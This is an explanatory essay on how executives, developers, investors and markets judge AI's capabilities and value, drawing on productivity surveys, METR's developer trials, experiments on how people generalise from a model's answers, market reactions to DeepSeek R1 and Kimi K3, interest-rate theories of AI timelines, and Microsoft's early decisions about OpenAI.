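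In surveys by two consulting firms that sell AI advice, leaders reported saving more time with AI than other employees did. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) covers 8,989 regular users of AI in white-collar jobs, and 60% of leaders said they saved at least eight hours a week, compared with 52% of managers and 42% of frontline staff. Section surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers and found a wider gap. Over 40% of executives said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, according to OODA Loop's *CEOs Say AI Is Making Work More Efficient*. CHRO Association's *The AI Efficiency Puzzle*, which appears to cite the same survey, reports that 40% of employees said it saved them no time at all.

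To save eight hours a week, an executive who used AI for 1.5 hours a week, the average in the four-country survey, would have to do nine and a half hours of work in that time, more than six times the usual speed. This is possible, especially if an agent works unattended, and BCG counted only regular users. But the 8-hour claims deserve some suspicion until somebody measures the time saved.

The gap also depends on the question. When McKinsey asked whether AI had improved people's own productivity, about 80% said yes, with little difference between top executives and junior staff. Their answers differed more on drawbacks such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, which 47% of middle managers and staff reported, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Some of this may reflect real differences in their work. For example, summarising long documents, which AI does well,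 probably takes up more of an executive's week than a payroll clerk's. A gap between managers and staff therefore doesn't show that either group is wrong.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, knows of only one study, its own, that has compared people's impressions of AI with AI's measured effect on the same people, using the same measure. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, the equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool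 or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

The results are easiest to compare for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Who estimated | Estimated change in time with AI | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| 34 economists | 39% less | 61 minutes |
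| 54 machine-learning specialists | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The specialists knew the study's design and could earn money for accuracy, but their forecasts were further off than the developers'. Knowing how AI models work evidently wasn't enough to predict how much the models would help experienced programmers on large projects they knew well.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would be slow, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predictions and how long the tasks took. But they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. It also fits their account of feedback, because the developers learned how long each task took with AI or without it, but never both, so hours of practice could not correct their estimate of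 AI's effect.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might have made the time seem shorter, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

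The trial had so few participants that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also doesn't describe current tools, because the trial ran from February to June 2025 and time horizons have grown many times longer since then.

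Researchers found a similar effect in tasks unrelated to programming. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. Most ChatGPT users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They did better than the others but overestimated how well they had done, even though accurate self-assessment earned them extra money.

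### Tasks that developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these estimates.

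The reason given is that many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains never entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

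The choice of tasks that developers submit can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on three quarters of a developer's work and 70% on the rest. The average saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the first kind of task, even a perfectly run trial will measure 10%.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people choosier, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that important or daunting tasks had been left out of that trial too, because random assignment might have barred developers from using AI. The 2025 slowdown may therefore have been smaller across all of the developers' work than in the trial.

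METR has since gone back to surveying people, though more carefully. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and distinguished speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but if the display hardly matters, the work is only slightly more valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to two times.

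For comparison, taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The true speedup for many programmers in early 2026 was probably between 1.2 and three times, a range too wide to be much help in setting a budget. METR gives some reasons to doubt the higher answers. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

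Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may favour enthusiasts. For future surveys inside AI companies, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff, because they might be less biased. Given how optimistic leaders were in the BCG and Section surveys, researchers should test that assumption before relying on it.

### Guessing AI's abilities from a few answers

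Nobody can try a model on everything, so people try it on a few tasks and generalise. This usually works with colleagues, because a person who can do calculus can almost certainly add, but AI models are less consistent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and get a similar-looking one wrong with equal confidence. A model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it will fail.

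In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 examples of how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did. Wrong answers tended to change people's minds more than right ones.

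The researchers then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best when users were willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst when users needed to be 99% sure, apparently because good answers from a strong model made people too confident about its other answers. But the scores at the 99% level were very close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best), and they rest on a statistical model of people's expectations rather than on people using the AI for real work. All eight models are also long out of date.

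The logic still holds for newer models, and Vafa and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary ones. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with all three. If they ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, whereas someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

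Practice doesn't always correct this. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave participants 60 maths problems to assign to a human or to an early version of ChatGPT, and told them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to assign the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. That would solve 72% of an equal mix. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything.

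This feedback was prompt, clear and frequent, as Kahneman and Klein require. But participants seem to have assumed that anything that can solve hard problems must be at least as good at easy ones. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other humanlike details and presented it as a "black box", the share who chose it for everything fell to 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that the abilities weren't.

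People can also judge AI too harshly. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they looked. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Afterwards, 49% of parents who saw the more reasonable kind of mistake asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind, even though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

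A newer experiment partly contradicts this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Bids were slightly lower after failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) than after failures on complex ones (25 cents), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think the pattern of failures may have been easy to see in both cases, so participants didn't need to rely on assumptions about what people find hard.

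Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. Someone who had seen nine successes in ten and expected that rate to continue should value each try at 45 cents, and someone who had seen five should value it at 25. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, so a 20-cent difference in value led to only a 6-cent difference in bids. Some of the caution was reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted their ability to do it.

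### What an executive learns from personal use

An executive who uses AI for an hour or two a week learns how well it does a small and unusual set of tasks. If a model writes an excellent speech, the executive may assume that it can also match invoices to orders, which seems easier. If it invents a client's name, the executive may decide against using it for legal research that it could do well. Both conclusions assume that a model's abilities are related in the same way as a person's.

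Many executives are also new to using AI at work. In the UK part of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the share of respondents who never used it at work fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. What they learn goes out of date quickly.

Personal use is still better than none. It shows what the tools are like to use and makes misleading demonstrations easier to spot. But it can't measure a productivity gain, because users don't see how much they would have done without AI. The developers in METR's trial had far more practice than most executives and knew their work intimately, yet they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

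A company can run its own comparison by randomly choosing which of a set of similar tasks staff do with AI, then recording the time and quality of the work. It needs more tasks than people tend to expect. METR's first trial used 246 and could only place the slowdown between 2% and 39%. With 20 similar tasks, the interval would be about three and a half times as wide, and the company could easily miss a gain or loss of 20%. Managers would also have to choose the tasks before randomly assigning them and insist that staff finish them all, or they would run into METR's problem of missing tasks.

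### Capability, adoption and profit

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had added to their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Profit depends on whether staff use AI and on many other factors, as well as on what the models can do, so AI could have improved over the year without changing this figure.

Suppose AI halves the time a task takes, the task fills 20% of staff hours, and staff use AI for 30% of it. The company saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% of its hours. If staff spend half of the saved time on work that customers will pay for, output rises by about 1.5%. If a much better model cuts the task time by three quarters and nothing else changes, output rises by only about 2.3%, before subtracting the cost of the better model.

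Several of these steps seem to go badly in practice. BCG reports that 66% of frontline users get little or no guidance on what to do with the time AI saves, and more than half don't put it into strategic work. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their company's use of AI. Competition can also push companies to pass savings on to customers, so AI could be very useful without raising profits.

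Even adoption is hard to measure. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of US companies used AI in late 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey that they cite found 18%. The gap is partly because the 78% is weighted by number of employees, and large companies use AI more. The surveys also define AI use differently, so an investor who hears an adoption rate needs to know which definition it is based on.

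McKinsey's 37% is also a weak measure of progress because it counts companies that report any effect on profit, however small. The figure would not have changed even if every one of them had doubled its gain from AI. The share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant would be more likely to reflect such a change, but it also stayed flat, at about 6%. Meanwhile, adoption grew, with the share of companies expanding AI across the whole business rising from 38% to 44%.

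A flat profit figure should lower someone's estimate of AI progress only to the extent that the figure is more likely if progress has stalled. Suppose an investor is 80% confident that AI is improving quickly. She thinks a flat figure has an 80% chance of appearing if progress has stalled and a 60% chance if it hasn't, because companies take so long to adapt. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall only to 75%. Benchmark results and a company's own trials test capability much more directly.

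The figure is better evidence about returns. The share of companies reporting a payoff from AI didn't grow in a year of heavy spending. That should worry chief executives who have promised shareholders a quick payoff, and investors whose valuations of AI developers assume that customers will soon earn enough from AI to pay much more for it.

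## Investment results and market prices

Investors back their views of AI with money, so their investments may be better evidence of what they believe than their survey answers. They also learn exactly how much each investment made or lost. But profits and losses are a poor measure of technical judgement, because a share price depends on what customers will pay for AI and how many rivals can sell the same thing, as well as on what AI will be able to do.

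Suppose an investor expects customers to spend $1 trillion a year on AI, and expects one developer to win 20% of that and keep 30% of its revenue as profit. The profit would be $60 billion a year. If AI improves exactly as the investor expected, but lower-priced rivals cut the developer's share to 15% and its margin to 10%, the profit is only $15 billion. The investor probably loses most of their investment despite having judged the technology correctly.

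### Picking start-ups from a summary

Venture investors often choose companies that have no revenue yet, based on little more than a description. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) tested how well experienced people do this, using the ratings that 251 entrepreneurs, investors and executives gave to 537 young ventures after reading short summaries, without meeting the founders. The founders never saw the ratings, so a high rating couldn't help a venture succeed by encouraging them.

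The evaluators could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. In those sectors, they picked up on more than the facts about the business and its founders that the researchers could code from the summaries. Their ratings didn't help in the other sectors, which included enterprise software and consumer web businesses.

Roberto (2015), a professor's summary of an earlier version of the study, describes the same pattern in 652 ventures from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Success meant getting a product to market. Highly rated ideas succeeded more often overall, but not in every kind of industry when the researchers grouped industries by how much research they do.

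This is likely because a summary of a research-heavy venture contains more information that helps predict its success. A reader with the right background can judge whether a medical device would work and whether doctors need it. Whether people will like an app depends more on design, timing and luck, which a summary can't convey. If so, investors should be better at judging pitches for a new AI chip than pitches from the many start-ups that sell software built on another company's model. Reaching the market is also much easier than making money for investors, so even the good result doesn't show that the evaluators could have run a profitable fund.

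Venture firms that succeed early tend to keep succeeding, but not necessarily because they are more skilled. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020), by Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson, found that for each extra company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, though the effect faded with time. The early winners had largely invested in the right industries and places at the right time, and they were no better than other firms at choosing these later. Their early success seems to have brought them better offers, because founders like to have well-known backers. An investor with an early stake in OpenAI might therefore keep doing well for years without understanding AI any better than competitors do.

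### Judging a company by its research record

Investors in listed companies have an easier way to judge research, by looking at a company's track record, but they seem to neglect it. *Misvaluing Innovation* (Cohen, Diether and Malloy, 2013) compared companies by how well their past research spending had turned into later sales growth. Companies that spend the same amount on research today can have very different records. Those with good records tended to keep doing well, including in patents and new products, but share prices didn't reflect this in advance.

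The researchers calculated that an investor who bought the shares of big research spenders with good records and bet against those with bad ones could have earned about 11% a year more than the usual measures of risk would predict. That is a large return for information anybody could calculate from published accounts. Other investors may have copied the strategy since 2013 and reduced the gain.

The method suits non-specialists because it doesn't require them to understand the research. It also relies on past sales, which are harder to exaggerate than a company's statements about its use of AI (a practice known as AI washing). But it needs many years of accounts. Anthropic filed to sell shares only in 2026, and a developer whose revenue grows 45% in three months has a short and unusual record. For now, the method is more useful for judging the older companies that make chips or buy AI.

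### DeepSeek and Nvidia's worst day

Investors' reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer affiliated with a hedge fund, can be used to test how they absorb technical news because the dates are well documented. In late December 2024, DeepSeek published a report on its V3 model, giving the training cost as $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates of the computing cost were about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

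On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model developed from V3, for anyone to download. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes R1 as roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1-preview.

US stock markets then traded for four days without a crash. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for training AI, lost 17% of its value. That was about $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then, according to Fortune (2025).

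Slow reading explains some of the delay, but it can't explain why so many people sold on the same day. The training cost and the warning that it left out earlier research had both been public since December, a month before the sell-off. That omission makes the cost a poor comparison with a rival's whole research budget.

The date of the crash fits a sudden rise in shared attention better. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tracked how often different groups on the social network Bluesky mentioned DeepSeek. Groups close to AI posted slightly more after the release on 20 January, while groups further away hardly reacted until 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Even the AI researchers' activity peaked after the crash, more than a week after the release.

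This is only indirect evidence about investors, because few Bluesky users trade Nvidia shares and many were probably posting about the crash itself. Still, market returns depend on attention as well as understanding. Someone who read the V3 report in December and bet against Nvidia would have made no money until other investors reached the same conclusion.

There was also real news about chip demand. If a developer could train and run a leading model so cheaply, analysts might have been greatly overestimating how many chips Nvidia would sell. The day's prices fit this explanation, and investors were evidently not just selling everything connected with AI. Chipmakers fell, but Meta, one of their largest customers, rose 1.9%, and Amazon rose 0.2%. (Fortune reported that both had tumbled, but they closed higher.) *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that the US companies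 most exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to the least exposed, as one would expect if cheaper models help the companies that use them.

Attention therefore best explains when the shares fell, and worry about chip demand best explains which ones did.

### Were the sellers wrong?

DeepSeek's efficiency did not destroy the demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier.

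Taboga's explanation is that cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. He estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens (pieces of words) when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. Even if every token had become 27 times cheaper, users would be spending about four times as much in total. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its customers may be unusually quick to try new models, so the calculation shows how total spending can rise when prices fall but doesn't measure the actual increase across the market.

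The sellers' fear didn't come true, but it might have been reasonable at the time. A hypothetical share might be worth $150 if chip demand keeps growing and $50 if it collapses. An investor who sees a 10% chance of collapse would pay $140. If the price then drops 17%, to about $116, investors have raised that chance to 34%. They still think growth is about twice as likely as collapse, so two years of growth can't prove that 34% was too high. Making the whole change in one day is harder to defend, because one of the main facts behind it was a month old.

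### A faster reaction to Kimi K3

Investors reacted almost immediately to Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The table shows Taboga's figures for both episodes. The DeepSeek figures cover the trading day of 27 January, and the Kimi figures run from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
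| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by nearly the same amount, but different companies lost the most. Kimi K3 was close to the best models, and a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run on it than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors therefore had little reason to expect lower chip sales, but more companies were now selling models of that quality. Until then, Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring model that anyone could download.

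Zhipu lost a third of its value between 15 and 17 July, although its models were as good as before. An investor who had judged Zhipu's technology correctly and bought its shares would have lost heavily because a competitor's technology improved.

Taboga does not claim that the two releases caused all of these changes. Both came during earnings season. In July 2026, chip shares were also already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Investors may have reacted faster the second time because they had learned from DeepSeek to watch Chinese releases, but two cases are too few to be sure.

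### What interest rates could reveal about AI timelines

A trader can react to DeepSeek without any view on whether AI will transform the whole economy, and share prices are a poor guide to that question. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that faster growth would raise companies' future profits but would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. AI that killed everyone would make shares worthless. A rise or fall in the stock market could therefore fit opposite expectations about AI.

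They suggest watching long-term real interest rates instead, which are what lenders earn after inflation. They define "transformative" AI as AI that either raises the growth of the world economy above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They argue that money is worth more to people when they have little of it, so people save in good years for leaner ones. People who expect to be enormously richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and those who expect to be dead also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

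The simplest version of the theory gives the real interest rate as

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

where ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, no extinction risk, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%.

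In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The theory has some support. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher long-term real rates have tended to come before faster growth. Chow and colleagues found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But this evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, since no country has sustained growth of 30% a year for decades.

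### How much would rates rise?

An investor who merely thinks transformative AI is possible should expect a much smaller effect than the jump from 3% to 31%. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If there is a probability p that by then its owner will be either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters, the bond is worth about 1 − p times its normal price. Its yearly yield rises by

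−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

A 20% chance of transformative AI adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yield, a 50% chance adds 2.3, and a 90% chance adds 7.7. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they have dismissed it.

Many other influences could hide a change of 0.7 points. Stephen Miran argued, while a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly pushing down the economy's underlying interest rate (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Federal Reserve officials have also debated how AI affects that rate.

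Some economists doubt that AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. If people expected AI to produce something they badly wanted, such as a treatment that slowed ageing, they might save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues consider models with new goods, but nobody knows which new goods AI would produce.

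Another objection is that low interest rates could be compatible with short timelines if the gains from AI are shared unevenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the return on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. In the model, people who own companies become rich, while those who live on wages have reason to fear for their income and buy safe assets.

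The disagreement also limits how an investor could profit from believing in short timelines. Someone who borrowed heavily at today's rates would benefit if rates rose as Chow and colleagues predict, but not in Maresca's model. An investor who bet on extinction and won would not be alive to use the winnings. Even well-informed believers might therefore not push rates up. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth hadn't shown up in interest rates.

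### Bond yields when new models come out

Changes in interest rates around a known date are easier to connect with AI than the level of rates, which depends on many slow influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

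To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they put the probability of such a large change occurring by chance at 3.9% for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For windows of 30 days it was 13%, which most economists would not count as significant.

The study also grouped the releases by how forecasts of AI progress changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to signal faster progress. For that group, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 0.7% of the time in the shorter windows and 4% of the time in the longer ones.

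Other events could still explain the fall in yields. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi reran their analysis without each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the encouraging releases, although some results were no longer statistically significant. An earlier version of their study covered only 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 releases gave results in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely.

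Bond investors thus seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. Under a simple version of the standard theory, their response would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If none of the effect wore off, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which seems too much to take literally because it is most of the growth that rich countries normally have.

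Explanations like Maresca's may fit better, since they allow good news about AI to lower yields while growth rises. Investors might also think that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi don't claim that their data can show which explanation is right.

Investors may also react differently to open AI models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which are not available to download. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the economist Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. If that holds up, investors are reacting to who will profit from AI as well as to how good it is.

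Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 showed no clear pattern around the same releases. Some investors may have learned about the models beforehand, since outside testers often have early access and yields began to move before the release dates. These results suggest that investors are paying attention to AI, but they don't show whether investors' expectations are accurate, because nobody yet knows how AI will affect growth.

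### What fund managers said in November 2026

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers received 169 responses in November 2026, from managers who together managed $461 billion. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that they had become much more cautious about technology shares within a month.

| | Share of fund managers |
|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology shares, October | 37% |
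| Net overweight in technology shares, November | 12% |
| Think companies are investing too much | 38%, a record |
| Expect a big AI cloud company to announce a cut in investment within six months | 52% |
| Expect a recession | 3% |

Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026) defines the net overweight as the share of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark portfolio, minus the share who hold less. The fall from 37% to 12% was in this difference, not in the share of the managers' money held in technology.

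In EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026), 34% of the fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk to markets, but they seemed less cautious in their own investments. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that they had reduced their cash to 3.6% of assets, which Bank of America called "uber-low", and that more of them were still overweight in technology shares than underweight.

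These answers are about spending and prices, so they are weak evidence of what the managers think AI can do. A manager could believe both that AI will soon outperform most lawyers and that cloud companies are building too many data centres, perhaps because competition will keep the price of AI low. Rapid progress in AI and Nvidia's growing sales therefore don't show that the managers were wrong to worry about returns.

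About half of the managers (52%) expect a large AI cloud company to announce a cut in investment by the middle of May 2027, which will be simple to check. If none does, those managers will have been wrong, but nobody will know how confident they were, because the 52% is the share who expect a cut, not the probability that any of them assigned to one.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Few investors have used specialist knowledge of AI as openly as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024. He also knew some economics, and Chow and colleagues describe his 2020 paper on growth and existential risk as important. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that developers would need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity to reach it. He then started a hedge fund with the same name,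 though he had never invested professionally.

The fund bought shares in companies that stood to benefit from AI development, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Over the same six months, the S&P 500 returned about 6% and an index of technology hedge funds returned about 7%.

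Luck could produce a start this impressive. Suppose that the returns of a fund with such concentrated holdings typically vary by 40 percentage points a year, or about 28 over six months. A fund with no skill would then beat the S&P 500 by 41 points about 7% of the time. If 20 such funds made independent bets, there would be a nearly 80% chance that at least one did this well, and journalists would write about that fund.

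The fund's investments were also correlated, because most of them would do well if companies kept building data centres. Its first six months therefore provide far less evidence than the roughly 150 independent bets needed to recognise a moderately skilled investor. A fairer test would compare the fund over several years with a basket of chip and power shares that someone could have bought after reading the essay. If the fund did no better than the basket, Aschenbrenner's knowledge would have helped him choose the industry but not the companies.

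Even a long record of profits wouldn't show that his timeline was right. The fund could make a lot of money from heavy spending on data centres even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2040. If AGI arrives in 2027 but runs on far fewer chips than he expected, he could lose money despite being right about the technology.

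## Documented decisions by leaders and investors

Lawsuits sometimes show what an investor saw, and whom they listened to, before deciding, which the investor's returns don't. The parties have to hand over old emails, and executives have to testify under oath. Microsoft's early decisions about OpenAI became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google and Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accuses it of abandoning its non-profit mission. His case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

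### Why Microsoft turned OpenAI down

In 2016 Microsoft charged OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $10 million for Azure cloud computing that had a list price of $60 million. OpenAI was using it up twice as fast as planned. In August 2017, after an OpenAI program had won at the video game Dota 2, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for about $300 million worth of computing so that a team of five AI players could compete against human teams.

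PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the discussion that followed inside Microsoft. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, reported that the deal would cost the company about $150 million. In January 2018 Nadella told colleagues that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) reports that Nadella admitted he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing. He also complained that there was "no real learning/feedback cycle back to our work", since Microsoft was only renting out hardware. Microsoft declined the deal, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

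Scott and Shum were right that no AGI breakthrough was imminent, and ChatGPT was almost five years away. But OpenAI could become very valuable to Microsoft long before it built AGI, and Zander came closest to seeing this. His worst case, which didn't depend on any opinion about AGI, was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition".

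Musk's claim was a poor guide for a different reason. According to a timeline OpenAI published, Musk said, also in January 2018, that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure unless it merged with Tesla, his car company. OpenAI is defending itself against Musk, so its summary deserves some caution. Musk may also have meant both statements, because a laboratory can be close to a breakthrough and short of money. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) report that he insisted in his emails that OpenAI had to raise billions to be relevant next to Google. Still, Nadella's email mentions only the optimistic statement.

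### Six months to copy a model

Scott changed his mind after Microsoft tried to match Google's work. He explained why in a June 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, became public in the Google case with large parts blacked out (Nadella and Scott, 2019).

Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive while OpenAI and Google's laboratories competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". The laboratories then used the computing systems they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. One of these models was Google's BERT-large, which had 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the design but took about six months to train the model because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so Scott put Google's lead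 at a year.

He could also see the effects in Google's products. Google Search had jumped 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft used to compare itself with Google, and Gmail's automatic sentence completion was "getting scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

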